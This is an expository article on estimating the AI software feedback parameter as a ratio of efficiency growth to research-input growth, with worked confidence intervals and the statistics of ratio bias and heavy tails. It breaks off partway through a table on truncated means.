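# Ratio estimates of the AI software feedback parameter and their confidence intervals

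## The feedback parameter as a ratio of two growth rates

The AI software feedback parameter, written $r$, is the long-run percentage gain in software efficiency for each one per cent increase in research input. Economists also call it the returns to research effort. Software efficiency means how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and it improves through better training methods, model designs and code. Doubling research input eventually quadruples efficiency if $r$ is 2, and raises it by about 41% if $r$ is 0.5.

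The feedback parameter $r$ matters because AI systems increasingly do AI research. Better software then supplies more research, which produces better software, and $r$ helps determine whether this loop speeds up or slows down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use $r$ to judge whether diminishing returns would prevent an "intelligence explosion", an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months. The quickest way to estimate $r$ is to divide one growth rate by another, which assumes a particular model of research.

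### The Jones law of motion

The model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting it, the law is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is efficiency and $I$ is research input, such as the number of researchers. The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$. Growth rates are in natural logs per year, so 0.69 means a doubling every year. The constant $\theta$ only sets the scale.

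The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to adding effort at a given moment, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further gains become as $A$ rises. When $\beta$ is positive, a research staff of fixed size produces ever slower percentage growth, so steady growth requires a growing staff. Consistent with this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had held roughly steady or declined.

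The feedback parameter is the ratio of the exponents, $r = \lambda/\beta$. To get from there to growth rates, take logs of both sides of the law:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln I$$

Then differentiate with respect to time, writing $g_I$ for the growth rate of research input:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_I - \beta g_A$$

If efficiency and input both grow exponentially, $g_A$ is constant and the left-hand side is zero. So $\beta g_A = \lambda g_I$, and

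$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

The ratio is attractive because estimating it takes little data. Estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately requires at least four dated measurements of $A$, as Erdil and colleagues show, and in practice many more. It also requires efficiency and input to move somewhat independently. When both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of the exponents. For most kinds of AI software, the only data available are an average growth rate over several years.

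Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put $g_A$ for language models at about 1.1, based on estimates of how fast training efficiency has improved. For input growth, they average two growth rates at OpenAI from late 2022 onwards, 1.3 for spending on compute and 0.85 for staff, with a weight of about two thirds on compute. This gives 1.15. Dividing 1.10 by 1.15 gives an $r$ of about 0.96, slightly below the critical value of 1.

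### Why the threshold is one

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers that the hardware can run, so research input is proportional to efficiency: $I = cA$ for some constant $c$. Putting this into the Jones law gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The growth rate now depends on $A$ alone. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning $r > 1$, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If $r < 1$, every gain lowers the growth rate and progress slows. If $r = 1$, the growth rate stays constant.

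Chan and colleagues work through a case above the threshold, with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. Infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months in total.

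In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, and treats curves that reach infinity as descriptions that may fit well over a large range of capability before some limit takes over. Chan and colleagues likewise expect $r$ to drop below 1 eventually, as progress runs into physical and computational limits.

Fading can be gradual. With $\lambda = 0.392$ and $\beta = 0.476$, values that Erdil and colleagues fitted to a chess program, $r$ is 0.825 and each doubling takes only about 6% longer than the last. The value of $r$ shows whether doubling times grow or shrink, but how fast they do so depends on the difference $\lambda - \beta$, which a ratio of growth rates does not determine. Ord uses $r$ for a different quantity, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which crosses 1 at the same point as $\lambda/\beta$ but otherwise takes different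 values (0.916 for the chess program).

The formula for $r$ can assume constant growth even if $r$ is not 1, because it describes a period before full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that the ratio comes from a historical period when companies kept hiring human researchers and AI did little of the research. Hiring could hold growth steady whatever the value of $r$. The forecast then removes the hiring and lets the loop run by itself, assuming that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Under full automation, growth is constant only if $r$ is exactly 1.

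That is a large assumption. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists built the Jones model for inputs and outputs growing by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research input by orders of magnitude within a few years. The threshold of 1 also depends on what $A$ measures. The step $I = cA$ holds naturally when $A$ measures the cost of running AI systems, but much of the available data concerns the cost of training them, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the threshold is less meaningful for such data. If research input grew as $A^k$ instead, the condition for acceleration would be $kr > 1$. The threshold can also be higher when research needs compute for experiments as well, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

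### Standard errors, confidence intervals and coverage

An estimate of 0.96 is of little use without some idea of how far off it might be. Estimates come from finite, noisy data, and different data would have produced a different number. The gap between the estimate and the true value that results is called the sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size.

When errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the chess program, Erdil and colleagues report an $r$ of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate is below the threshold, but the interval includes values above it.

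The "95%" refers to the procedure's coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. If efficiency grows at 1.10 a year and a hundred teams measure it independently, each with a standard error of 0.30, about 95 of their intervals will contain 1.10. If every team wrongly believes that its standard error is 0.15, the intervals will be half as wide and only about 67 will contain 1.10. The teams will still report them as 95% intervals, and a reader can't detect the error from a single interval.

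The language-model figures need standard errors of their own. Let $s_A$ and $s_I$ stand for those of the two growth rates, and take some illustrative values. With $s_A = 0.30$, the 95% interval for $g_A = 1.10$ is 0.51 to 1.69. For $g_I = 1.15$, consider three levels of precision, with errors unrelated to those in $g_A$:

| Case | $s_I$ | 95% interval for $g_I$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.76 to 1.54 |
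| B | 0.50 | 0.17 to 2.13 |
| C | 0.70 | −0.22 to 2.52 |

The estimate of $r$ is 0.96 in all three cases. In case C, however, the confidence interval for input growth includes zero, which is a problem because input growth is the denominator of $r$.

### When the formula itself is wrong

All of this assumes that dividing the true growth rates would give the true $r$, which is not always the case. The clearest example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development has left unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing speed. They measured research input by counting the tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes to the program.

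Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests grew 23% a year, so dividing the two gives an $r$ of about 2.4. (If those are ordinary percentages, converting them to natural logs first lowers $r$ only to 2.1.) Fitting a version of the Jones law with random jumps to the whole series (about 255 measurements of efficiency and daily data on tests) gave 0.825. The fit used maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost three and fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

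The derivation shows where a gap like this can come from. Before the step that assumes constant growth, the law can be rearranged as

$$\frac{g_A}{g_I} = r - \frac{1}{\beta g_I}\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt}$$

The ratio therefore overstates $r$ while efficiency growth is slowing and understates it while growth is speeding up. On the fitted values, input growth of 0.23 could sustain efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 0.23, or about 0.19 a year, but Stockfish's efficiency grew at 0.55 a year. Part of that growth came from a jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted law implies that the rest came from easy early gains and that the growth rate was falling.

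If input grows at a constant rate, $g_A$ falls towards its steady value $r g_I$, and once it is close the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of about $\lambda g_I$ a year. For Stockfish that rate is 0.392 × 0.23, or 0.09, so half the gap remains after nearly eight years, and the data cover only about eleven. A small $\lambda$ can therefore make the ratio of growth rates a poor estimate of $r$. Erdil and colleagues prove a related result: for steadily rising inputs, the ratio approaches the true $r$ as $\lambda$ becomes large.

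Dividing the two growth rates works much better for US productivity, where the data cover 66 years. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input grew 5.15%, which gives a ratio of 0.27, compared with 0.245 from the full fit. At the fitted $\lambda$ of 1.33, which is very uncertain, half the gap between productivity growth and its long-run rate closes in about ten years, so growth had time to settle.

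AI is probably an intermediate case. Research input has grown so fast that adjustment should be quick. At $g_I = 1.15$, half the gap closes in about seven months if $\lambda$ is 1, and in about eighteen months if $\lambda$ is 0.4. But the OpenAI figures span only about three years. Ho and Whitfill assume constant software progress because they have only an average rate. They consider the evidence for constant progress weak, and suggest that the arrival of reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. If so, the ratio would understate $r$. Measuring the two growth rates over different periods can also distort the ratio. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth measured mainly between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth measured largely since late 2022, and acknowledges the mismatch.

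The Stockfish fit may also be wrong. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that testing effort affects progress ($p = 0.004$), but they could not rule out that causation also runs the other way, with volunteers contributing more when the program seems promising. Still, when the two estimates disagree this much, the fit deserves more trust than the ratio because it uses the timing of every change in the series, which the ratio discards, and does not require steady growth.

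A confidence interval for the ratio accounts only for sampling error. If both Stockfish growth rates were measured perfectly, the standard errors would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point at 2.4. If the true value is anywhere near 0.825, that interval has zero coverage, and more data of the same kind would not improve the coverage.

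## Estimating the two growth rates, their errors and their covariance

Researchers infer efficiency growth, $g_A$, from benchmark scores and training budgets, and input growth, $g_I$, from headcounts and company accounts. They publish the two rates in different units, with ranges defined in different ways. Before taking their ratio, an analyst has to put both rates on one scale and estimate their errors.

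### Converting to natural logs per year

A doubling time of $T$ years corresponds to a growth rate of $g = \ln 2 / T$. A yearly multiple $m$ corresponds to $\ln m$, and a yearly increase of $p$ per cent to $\ln(1 + p/100)$. Tripling every year, doubling every 7.6 months and growing by 200% a year are therefore all the same rate, 1.10. Tadepalli quotes headcount growth of 140% a year for AI labs, which is a rate of 0.88, not 1.40.

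Differences in growth look larger as annual multiples than as the log growth rates used to estimate $r$. In a review of software progress, Epoch AI favours an efficiency gain of about 10× a year over the 3× used in some earlier estimates of $r$, and expects the change to raise those estimates several-fold. But in logs, $g_A$ rises only from 1.10 to 2.30, which roughly doubles $r$.

Rounding also adds error, because a gain published as "3×" could be anything from 2.5× to 3.5×, or 0.92 to 1.25 in logs. Dividing by input growth of 1.15 gives an $r$ between 0.80 and 1.09, so rounding alone can put the estimate on either side of the threshold.

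A symmetric range of doubling times becomes an asymmetric range of growth rates. A doubling time of 8 ± 4 months corresponds to a central growth rate of 1.04 per year, with a range from 0.69 (doubling in 12 months) to 2.08 (doubling in 4 months). The lower end is 0.35 below the central rate and the upper end is 1.04 above it. The order of converting and averaging also affects the result. The mean of 4 and 12 months is 8 months, which converts to 1.04 per year, but the mean of the two rates is 1.39. Since $r$ is a ratio of growth rates, it is safer to convert doubling times to rates before averaging.

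### From a published interval to a standard error

If an estimate has a roughly normal error, the width of its confidence interval reveals the standard error:

$$s = \frac{U - L}{2z}$$

Here $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower limits, already in logs per year, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.645 for 90% and 1.28 for 80%.

The formula works well for *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the falling price of running AI models at a fixed benchmark score. The paper used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. Tadepalli reports its result for one benchmark of graduate-level science questions as 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. The interval is symmetric in logs, where the estimate is 1.17 and the limits are 0.43 and 1.91, each 0.74 away. Its width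 is 1.48, so the standard error is 1.48/3.29, or 0.45.

Dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives a poor standard error when the interval is still skewed in logs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. Tadepalli gives this estimate in logs as 1.27, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61, which extends 0.60 below the estimate and 2.34 above it. The calculation gives a standard error of 0.75, and so a symmetric interval of −0.20 to 2.74. That interval includes declining efficiency, which the published one excludes, and omits growth rates between 2.74 and 3.61.

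With an interval like this, the best option is to keep the full distribution, if the researchers released it. Otherwise, an analyst can use the half of the interval relevant to the question. Here, dividing 1.27 by 1.15 gives an $r$ of 1.10. To assess whether the true value might be below 1, the analyst would use the lower half, which implies a standard error of about 0.31.

Another way to handle skew is to assume that the growth rate is log-normal, as Tadepalli does when pooling estimates, but this adds skew to estimates that have none. For the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, it would change the 90% range of 0.43 to 1.91 into 0.56 to 2.46, which raises the upper limit from 6.75× a year to nearly 12×.

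Some published ranges can't be converted to a standard error. Epoch AI's estimate of 10× a year has an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The formula gives 1.26, but the range describes one researcher's beliefs after reading the literature, not how an estimate would vary across repeated samples. A range that spans the results of several methods doesn't measure sampling variation either. For trends fitted to a handful of points, the standard error can be recovered, but the intervals use critical values above 1.96, so dividing their width by 3.92 overstates it.

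Even a well-behaved interval can be too narrow. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), the study behind the widely used 3× figure, originally found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In natural logs, this is a growth rate of 0.99 a year, with limits of 0.58 and 1.85 and a standard error of about 0.32. Epoch AI lists a newer interval for the same study, calculated on updated data, of 1.5× to 64× a year, which raises the upper limit in logs from 1.85 to 4.16.

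### Current estimates of efficiency growth

Changing the numerator alone can change $r$ substantially. The 4.5-month doubling time in the forecast by Chan and colleagues corresponds to a $g_A$ of about 1.85. Dividing that by the same denominator, 1.15, gives an $r$ of 1.6 instead of 0.96.

Their doubling time comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled a system's capability $C$ as

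$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the compute used to train it, $k$ is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and the efficiency growth rate is $\Delta b / k$. The researchers estimated $k$ within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and averaged the results to get 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The ratio is 1.77, or about 6× a year.

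This $g_A$ is therefore itself a ratio, and its denominator, $k$, is poorly measured. Estimates of $k$ for the three families range from 0.12, which implies a gain of about 20× a year, to 0.20, which implies about 4×. The published interval for each family includes only the scatter of $b$ over time and leaves out the error in $k$.

Other ways of fitting the same capability scores give very different estimates. Estimating $k$ from all models with known compute, instead of within families, gives 3.5× a year with a 95% interval of 2.6× to 4.8×. Ho and colleagues warn that this $k$ is probably too high, because newer models had both more compute and better algorithms. Regressing capability on compute and release date together gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. The two intervals don't overlap. Each covers only the sampling error of one method, and the choice of method matters more than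 that error.

Another assumption is that $k$ is constant. If new algorithms make compute more productive, the saving grows with the scale of training and no single $g_A$ describes it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests this with a regression of benchmark scores on log compute that lets the effect of compute change between periods. The changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that $k$ is constant, because the estimates are so imprecise that the test could easily miss a real change. In the baseline period, the effect was 0.642 with a standard error of 0.252, or 39% of the estimate.

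The newest published estimate, Tadepalli's from October 2026, pools four older ones. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate of 1.17 from Gundlach and colleagues and splits the rest equally among *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (0.99), a study of image classification (0.92), and a study that retrained older model designs and attributed most of their gains to growing scale (0.09 once those gains are removed). The weighted average is 0.92, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02.

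Tadepalli sets the width of that range by averaging the spreads of the individual sources, which leaves out the disagreement between sources. The weighted standard deviation of the four central estimates is 0.38, about as large as the average spread within a source. Including this disagreement would raise the overall standard deviation from about 0.37 to 0.53.

| Estimate | $g_A$ | Range | $r$ if $g_I = 1.15$ |
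|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pool of four | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 (95%) | 0.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices of open models | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 (90%) | 1.02 |
| Ho and colleagues, $k$ from all models | 1.25 | 0.96 to 1.57 (95%) | 1.09 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.67 to 3.61 (95%) | 1.10 |
| Ho and colleagues, $k$ within families | 1.77 | no single interval | 1.54 |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 2.30 | 0.69 to 3.91 (80%, subjective) | 2.00 |
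| Ho and colleagues, joint regression | 3.00 | 1.95 to 3.69 (95%) | 2.61 |

Most of these figures capture little of the progress in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a reasoning model or assistant, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Some methods assume that every lab has equally good software at a given date. Epoch AI reports an argument that relaxing this assumption could lower the growth rate estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by a factor of up to nine.

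### Building the denominator from labour and compute

In symbols, Ho and Whitfill's weighted average of compute growth $g_K$ and staff growth $g_L$ is

$$g_I = w g_K + (1 - w) g_L = 0.67 \times 1.30 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$$

The weight $w$ is the percentage increase in research input from 1% more compute. In a competitive market it equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. It rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes stock-based pay and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint of the two estimates.

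If the error in the weight is unrelated to the other errors, the variance of the sum is approximately

$$s_I^2 \approx w^2 s_K^2 + (1-w)^2 s_L^2 + 2w(1-w)s_{KL} + (g_K - g_L)^2 s_w^2$$

where $s_K$, $s_L$ and $s_w$ are the standard errors of compute growth, staff growth and the weight, and $s_{KL}$ is the covariance of the two growth estimates. Covariance measures how far two errors tend to go in the same direction. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard errors.

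The weight matters very little. If every value from 0.59 to 0.75 is equally likely, $s_w$ is 0.046. The last term multiplies this by the gap between the growth rates, 0.45, so it contributes about 0.02 to $s_I$. Moving the weight from one end of the range to the other changes $g_I$ from 1.12 to 1.19 and $r$ from 0.99 to 0.93.

The errors in the growth rates matter much more, and Ho and Whitfill give no standard errors for them. If $s_K$ is 0.25 and $s_L$ is 0.20, then $s_I$ is 0.18 with uncorrelated errors, 0.21 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.23 with perfect correlation. The errors are probably positively correlated, because a lab that raises money spends it on both chips and people.

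Proxies for research input are another source of error. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses headcounts that mix researchers with operations and product staff, and assumes that every lab's research compute is one third of its training compute in every year. These proxies bias the growth rates only if the true proportions change over time, because a constant factor drops out of a growth rate. If researchers fell from 60% to 30% of a lab's staff over three years, total headcount would overstate the growth of research staff by $\ln 2 / 3$, or 0.23 a year.

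The units are also inconsistent, because the compute growth of 1.30 is growth in spending, while staff growth is growth in headcount. Tadepalli quotes a hardware improvement of about 1.3× a year per dollar, which would add 0.26 to the growth of physical compute. Input growth would then be about 1.33 and $r$ about 0.83.

Leaving compute out, by contrast, raises $r$. Tadepalli's main calculation uses only staff at leading labs, which grew at 0.86 a year, and an efficiency growth rate of 1.10 would then give an $r$ of 1.28. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 in logs, which would put $r$ above 5. A value that high is hard to accept, but academic and other outside research contributes to progress at the labs, so the right denominator may well be lower than one based on OpenAI's figures.

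### Covariance between the two rates

The two estimates may also err together. Write $e_A$ and $e_I$ for their errors, and put hats on estimated values. The error in the ratio is exactly

$$\hat r - r = \frac{e_A - r e_I}{\hat g_I}$$

The numerator of this fraction has variance

$$s_A^2 + r^2 s_I^2 - 2 r s_{AI}$$

where $s_{AI}$ is the covariance of the two errors. If it is positive, the analyst tends to overestimate both rates at once, the mistakes partly cancel in the division, and the ratio is more precise. If it is negative, an overestimate of efficiency growth tends to come with an underestimate of input growth, and both push $r$ upwards.

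The correlation between the errors can have a large effect on the standard deviation of $e_A - r e_I$. In case B of the running example, where $s_A$ is 0.30 and $s_I$ is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.56 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.42 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.68 at −0.5. It ranges from 0.18 at a correlation of 1 to 0.78 at −1, so an analyst who knows nothing about the correlation can use 0.78 as an upper bound.

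Positive covariance arises when both rates respond to the same events. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and its growth rate settles within months at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of that compute. A period of unusually generous funding would therefore raise both rates above their long-run averages. If efficiency growth responded fully, $e_A$ would equal $r e_I$ and the errors would cancel. Estimates from different periods lose this cancellation, which is a good reason to measure both rates over the same period and at the same labs.

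Negative covariance comes from shared data on compute. Rearranging the capability equation of Ho and colleagues gives

$$g_A = \frac{1}{k}\frac{dC}{dt} - g_F$$

where $g_F$ is the growth rate of training compute. Efficiency growth is the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain, so underestimating compute growth by 0.20 overestimates $g_A$ by 0.20. If the same compute figures also feed the denominator with a weight of 0.67, they make $g_I$ too low by 0.13. Correcting both would take $r$ from 0.96 to 0.70.

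The covariance can be estimated when both rates are trends fitted to the same dates. With ordinary least squares and errors that are unrelated from one date to the next, the correlation between the two slopes equals the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the deviations of the data from their trend lines. This is seldom possible with published rates. Tadepalli draws the two rates independently in simulations, reasoning that they come from unrelated data. Independence is a reasonable assumption for measurement errors, but a common cause such as funding could still make the rates correlated.

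The joint growth of software and compute can bias the ratio as well as affect its precision through the covariance. Chan and colleagues point out that some measured software gains may have been possible only because compute was rising. If so, $r$ would be lower once compute stopped growing, and an interval with the right covariance would still be centred on too high a value.

### The inputs to the running example

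The running example keeps Ho and Whitfill's growth rates of 1.10 and 1.15. More recent work would support a higher numerator, but these values put $r$ close to 1, where the choice of interval matters most.

The illustrative standard error $s_A = 0.30$ is close to the 0.32 implied by the original interval in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and below the 0.45 implied by the work of Gundlach and colleagues. For the denominator, case A ($s_I = 0.20$) resembles the calculation above with moderate errors in compute and staff growth. Cases B (0.50) and C (0.70) also include uncertainty about which people and which compute to count, because the alternatives above range from 0.21 to 1.33. Treating that uncertainty as sampling error is a simplification.

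Zero covariance is an assumption too. The two rates come from largely separate data, and the likely sources of covariance work in opposite directions.

Dividing $g_I$ by its standard error gives the denominator z-score, the number of standard errors between estimated input growth and zero. It is 5.75 in case A, 2.30 in case B and 1.64 in case C.

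## Why the ratio of two noisy estimates is biased and heavy-tailed

Suppose the true growth rates are those of the running example, 1.10 for efficiency and 1.15 for research input, so the true $r$ is 0.96. Many teams each estimate both rates and divide the efficiency rate by the research input rate. Even if the errors in each rate average to zero across the teams, the errors in the ratios don't, and some of the ratios can be very far from 0.96.

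### The upward bias

The bias comes from the denominator. In case A, input growth has a standard error of 0.20. A team that underestimates it by 0.20 gets 1.10/0.95, or 1.16, while a team that overestimates it by 0.20 gets 1.10/1.35, or 0.81. These ratios average 0.99, above the correct 1.10/1.15, or 0.96, because the underestimate raises the ratio more than the overestimate lowers it. Guillot (2017), in *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions such as $1/x$.

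To find the size of the bias, write each estimate as the true value times one plus a proportional error: $\hat g_A = g_A(1+u)$ and $\hat g_I = g_I(1+v)$. Then

$$\hat r = r\,\frac{1+u}{1+v} \approx r\,(1+u)(1 - v + v^2) \approx r\,(1 + u - v - uv + v^2)$$

Both $u$ and $v$ average zero. The average of $v^2$ is $cv_I^2$, where $cv_I$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the true value. The average of $uv$ is $\rho\, cv_A\, cv_I$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of the two errors. So

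$$E[\hat r] \approx r\,(1 + cv_I^2 - \rho\, cv_A\, cv_I)$$

When the errors are uncorrelated, the bias doesn't depend on the precision of the numerator. It equals $cv_I^2$, which is 3% in case A, 19% in case B and 37% in case C. Halving the standard error of input growth cuts the bias to a quarter.

Positive correlation reduces the bias. In case B, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 19% to 13%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 25%. In case A, a correlation of 0.64 would remove it.

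The approximation leaves out higher powers of $v$. If the errors are normal and uncorrelated, keeping them gives

$$1 + cv_I^2 + 3\,cv_I^4 + 15\,cv_I^6 + 105\,cv_I^8 + \dots$$

In case A, the second correction is only 0.3%, so 3% is a good answer. In case B, the successive corrections are 19%, 11%, 10% and 13%, so 19% is a rough figure at best. In case C, the second correction (41%) is larger than the first (37%), so the formula is unreliable. The terms grow in case A too, but only after the seventeenth. The series never converges, because the ratio has no finite mean.

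### Why the mean does not exist

A ratio is enormous when its denominator is close to zero. For $\hat r$ to exceed some large number $x$, the estimate of input growth must lie between zero and $\hat g_A/x$. The width of that range is proportional to $1/x$. If the estimate has a positive probability density at zero, written $f_I(0)$, the chance of landing in the range is proportional to $1/x$ as well. With independent errors,

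$$P(\hat r > x) \approx \frac{f_I(0)\,E|\hat g_A|}{x}$$

and the chance of a ratio below $-x$ is about the same.

The tail probability declines very slowly. In case B the constant multiplying $1/x$ is 0.062, so about one estimate in 1,600 exceeds 100 and one in 16,000 exceeds 1,000. The average size of a ratio is the area under its tail probability, and the area under $1/x$ is infinite because each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds the same amount. The positive and negative sides both contribute infinite amounts, so the mean is undefined. The variance doesn't exist either, since it requires a mean.

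In the simplest example, where both true growth rates are zero and the errors are independent and normal, $\hat r$ follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with half its probability between $-s_A/s_I$ and $s_A/s_I$. This distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Averaging independent draws does not narrow it, because the mean of any number of them has the same distribution as a single draw (Franz 2007, *Ratios*).

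Real growth rates are not zero, but the tails have the same form. The exact distribution for two normal estimates usually goes under the name of David Hinkley, who published it in 1969, although Hanč, Hančová and Borovský (2024), in *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio*, trace the derivation back to Edgar Fieller in 1932. The version in Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, is easier to read. Any ratio of jointly normal variables can be shifted and rescaled into

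$$T = \frac{a + X}{b + Y}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables and $a$ and $b$ are constants, neither of them negative. With uncorrelated errors, $a = g_A/s_A$, $b = g_I/s_I$ and $\hat r = (s_A/s_I)\,T$. In the running example $a$ is 3.67, and $b$ is the denominator z-score: 5.75, 2.30 or 1.64. The density of $T$ is

$$f(t) = \frac{e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2}}{\pi(1+t^2)}\left[1 + q\,e^{q^2/2}\int_0^q e^{-x^2/2}dx\right], \qquad q = \frac{b+at}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

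The factor $1/\pi(1+t^2)$ is the Cauchy density. When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the other factors equal 1 and the distribution is exactly Cauchy. Otherwise the bracket shifts most of the probability towards the true ratio. Far from the centre, $q$ approaches $a$ or $-a$ and the bracket approaches a constant, so the tails are Cauchy. Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec (2004) prove this for correlated errors as well in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables*. A more precise denominator makes the tails thinner by a constant factor, but they still fall as $1/x$, so the mean doesn't exist.

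### When the ratio looks normal

In many applications the tails hold so little probability that nobody would ever notice them. If the denominator's estimate is almost never negative, Marsaglia shows that the distribution is very close to

$$P(\hat r < t) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,g_I - g_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2 - 2t\,s_{AI} + t^2 s_I^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and $s_{AI}$ is the covariance of the errors. Setting $t$ to the true ratio makes the numerator zero and the probability one half. The true $r$ is then the median of the estimates, even though their average is too high.

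Negative denominators upset this result slightly. They turn what should have been large positive ratios into negative ones, which pulls the median down. Allowing for them gives these figures for the running example:

| Case | Bias from the formula | Chance of a negative denominator | Chance that $\hat r$ exceeds 2 | Median of $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | about 4 in a billion | 0.8% | 0.96 |
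| B | 19% | 1.1% | 11% | 0.94 |
| C | 37% | 5.0% | 15% | 0.88 |

In case C, the formula puts the mean of the ratio 37% above $r$, while the median is 8% below it. Whether the ratio "overestimates $r$" therefore depends on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median.

A ratio can be close to this distribution without being close to normal. Marsaglia's rule of thumb is that the ratio is nearly normal if $a$ is below 2.256 and $b$ is above 4. Case A meets the condition on $b$ but not the one on $a$. When $a$ is small, the numerator's symmetric errors dominate. A larger $a$ means a more precise numerator, so more of the spread in the ratio comes from dividing by a noisy number, which stretches the upper side.

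Díaz-Francés and Rubio (2013), in *On the existence of a normal approximation to the distribution*, proved that under certain conditions the ratio of two estimates with independent errors has a normal approximation, centred on the true ratio with standard deviation $r\sqrt{cv_A^2 + cv_I^2}$. An online worked example, *The distribution of the ratio of two independent normals*, gives the main condition as a denominator $cv$ below 0.1. No case in the running example meets this condition, since the $cv$ is 0.17, 0.43 or 0.61. Input growth of 1.15 would need a standard error below 0.115 to meet it.

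In case A, the normal approximation is fairly accurate near the centre but much less so in the upper tail. With a standard deviation of 0.31, it gives a chance of about 0.04% that an estimate exceeds 2, but the actual chance is about twenty times as high. A published $r$ of 2 is therefore weaker evidence against a true value near 1 than a symmetric error bar would suggest.

Correlation can restore normality. Marsaglia's formula for correlated errors is

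$$a = \frac{|g_A/s_A - \rho\, g_I/s_I|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, $a$ falls to 0.91 in case A, and the ratio passes the test. The errors partly cancel, which removes much of the skew.

### What the bias formula describes

The formula gives the mean of a distribution that has no mean. To see how it can still be useful, discard every estimate in which input growth falls below some small cutoff. The remaining ratios do have a mean. In case B it depends on the cutoff:

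| Discard if estimated $g_I$ is below | Share discarded | Mean of the remaining ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.22 | 0.95 |
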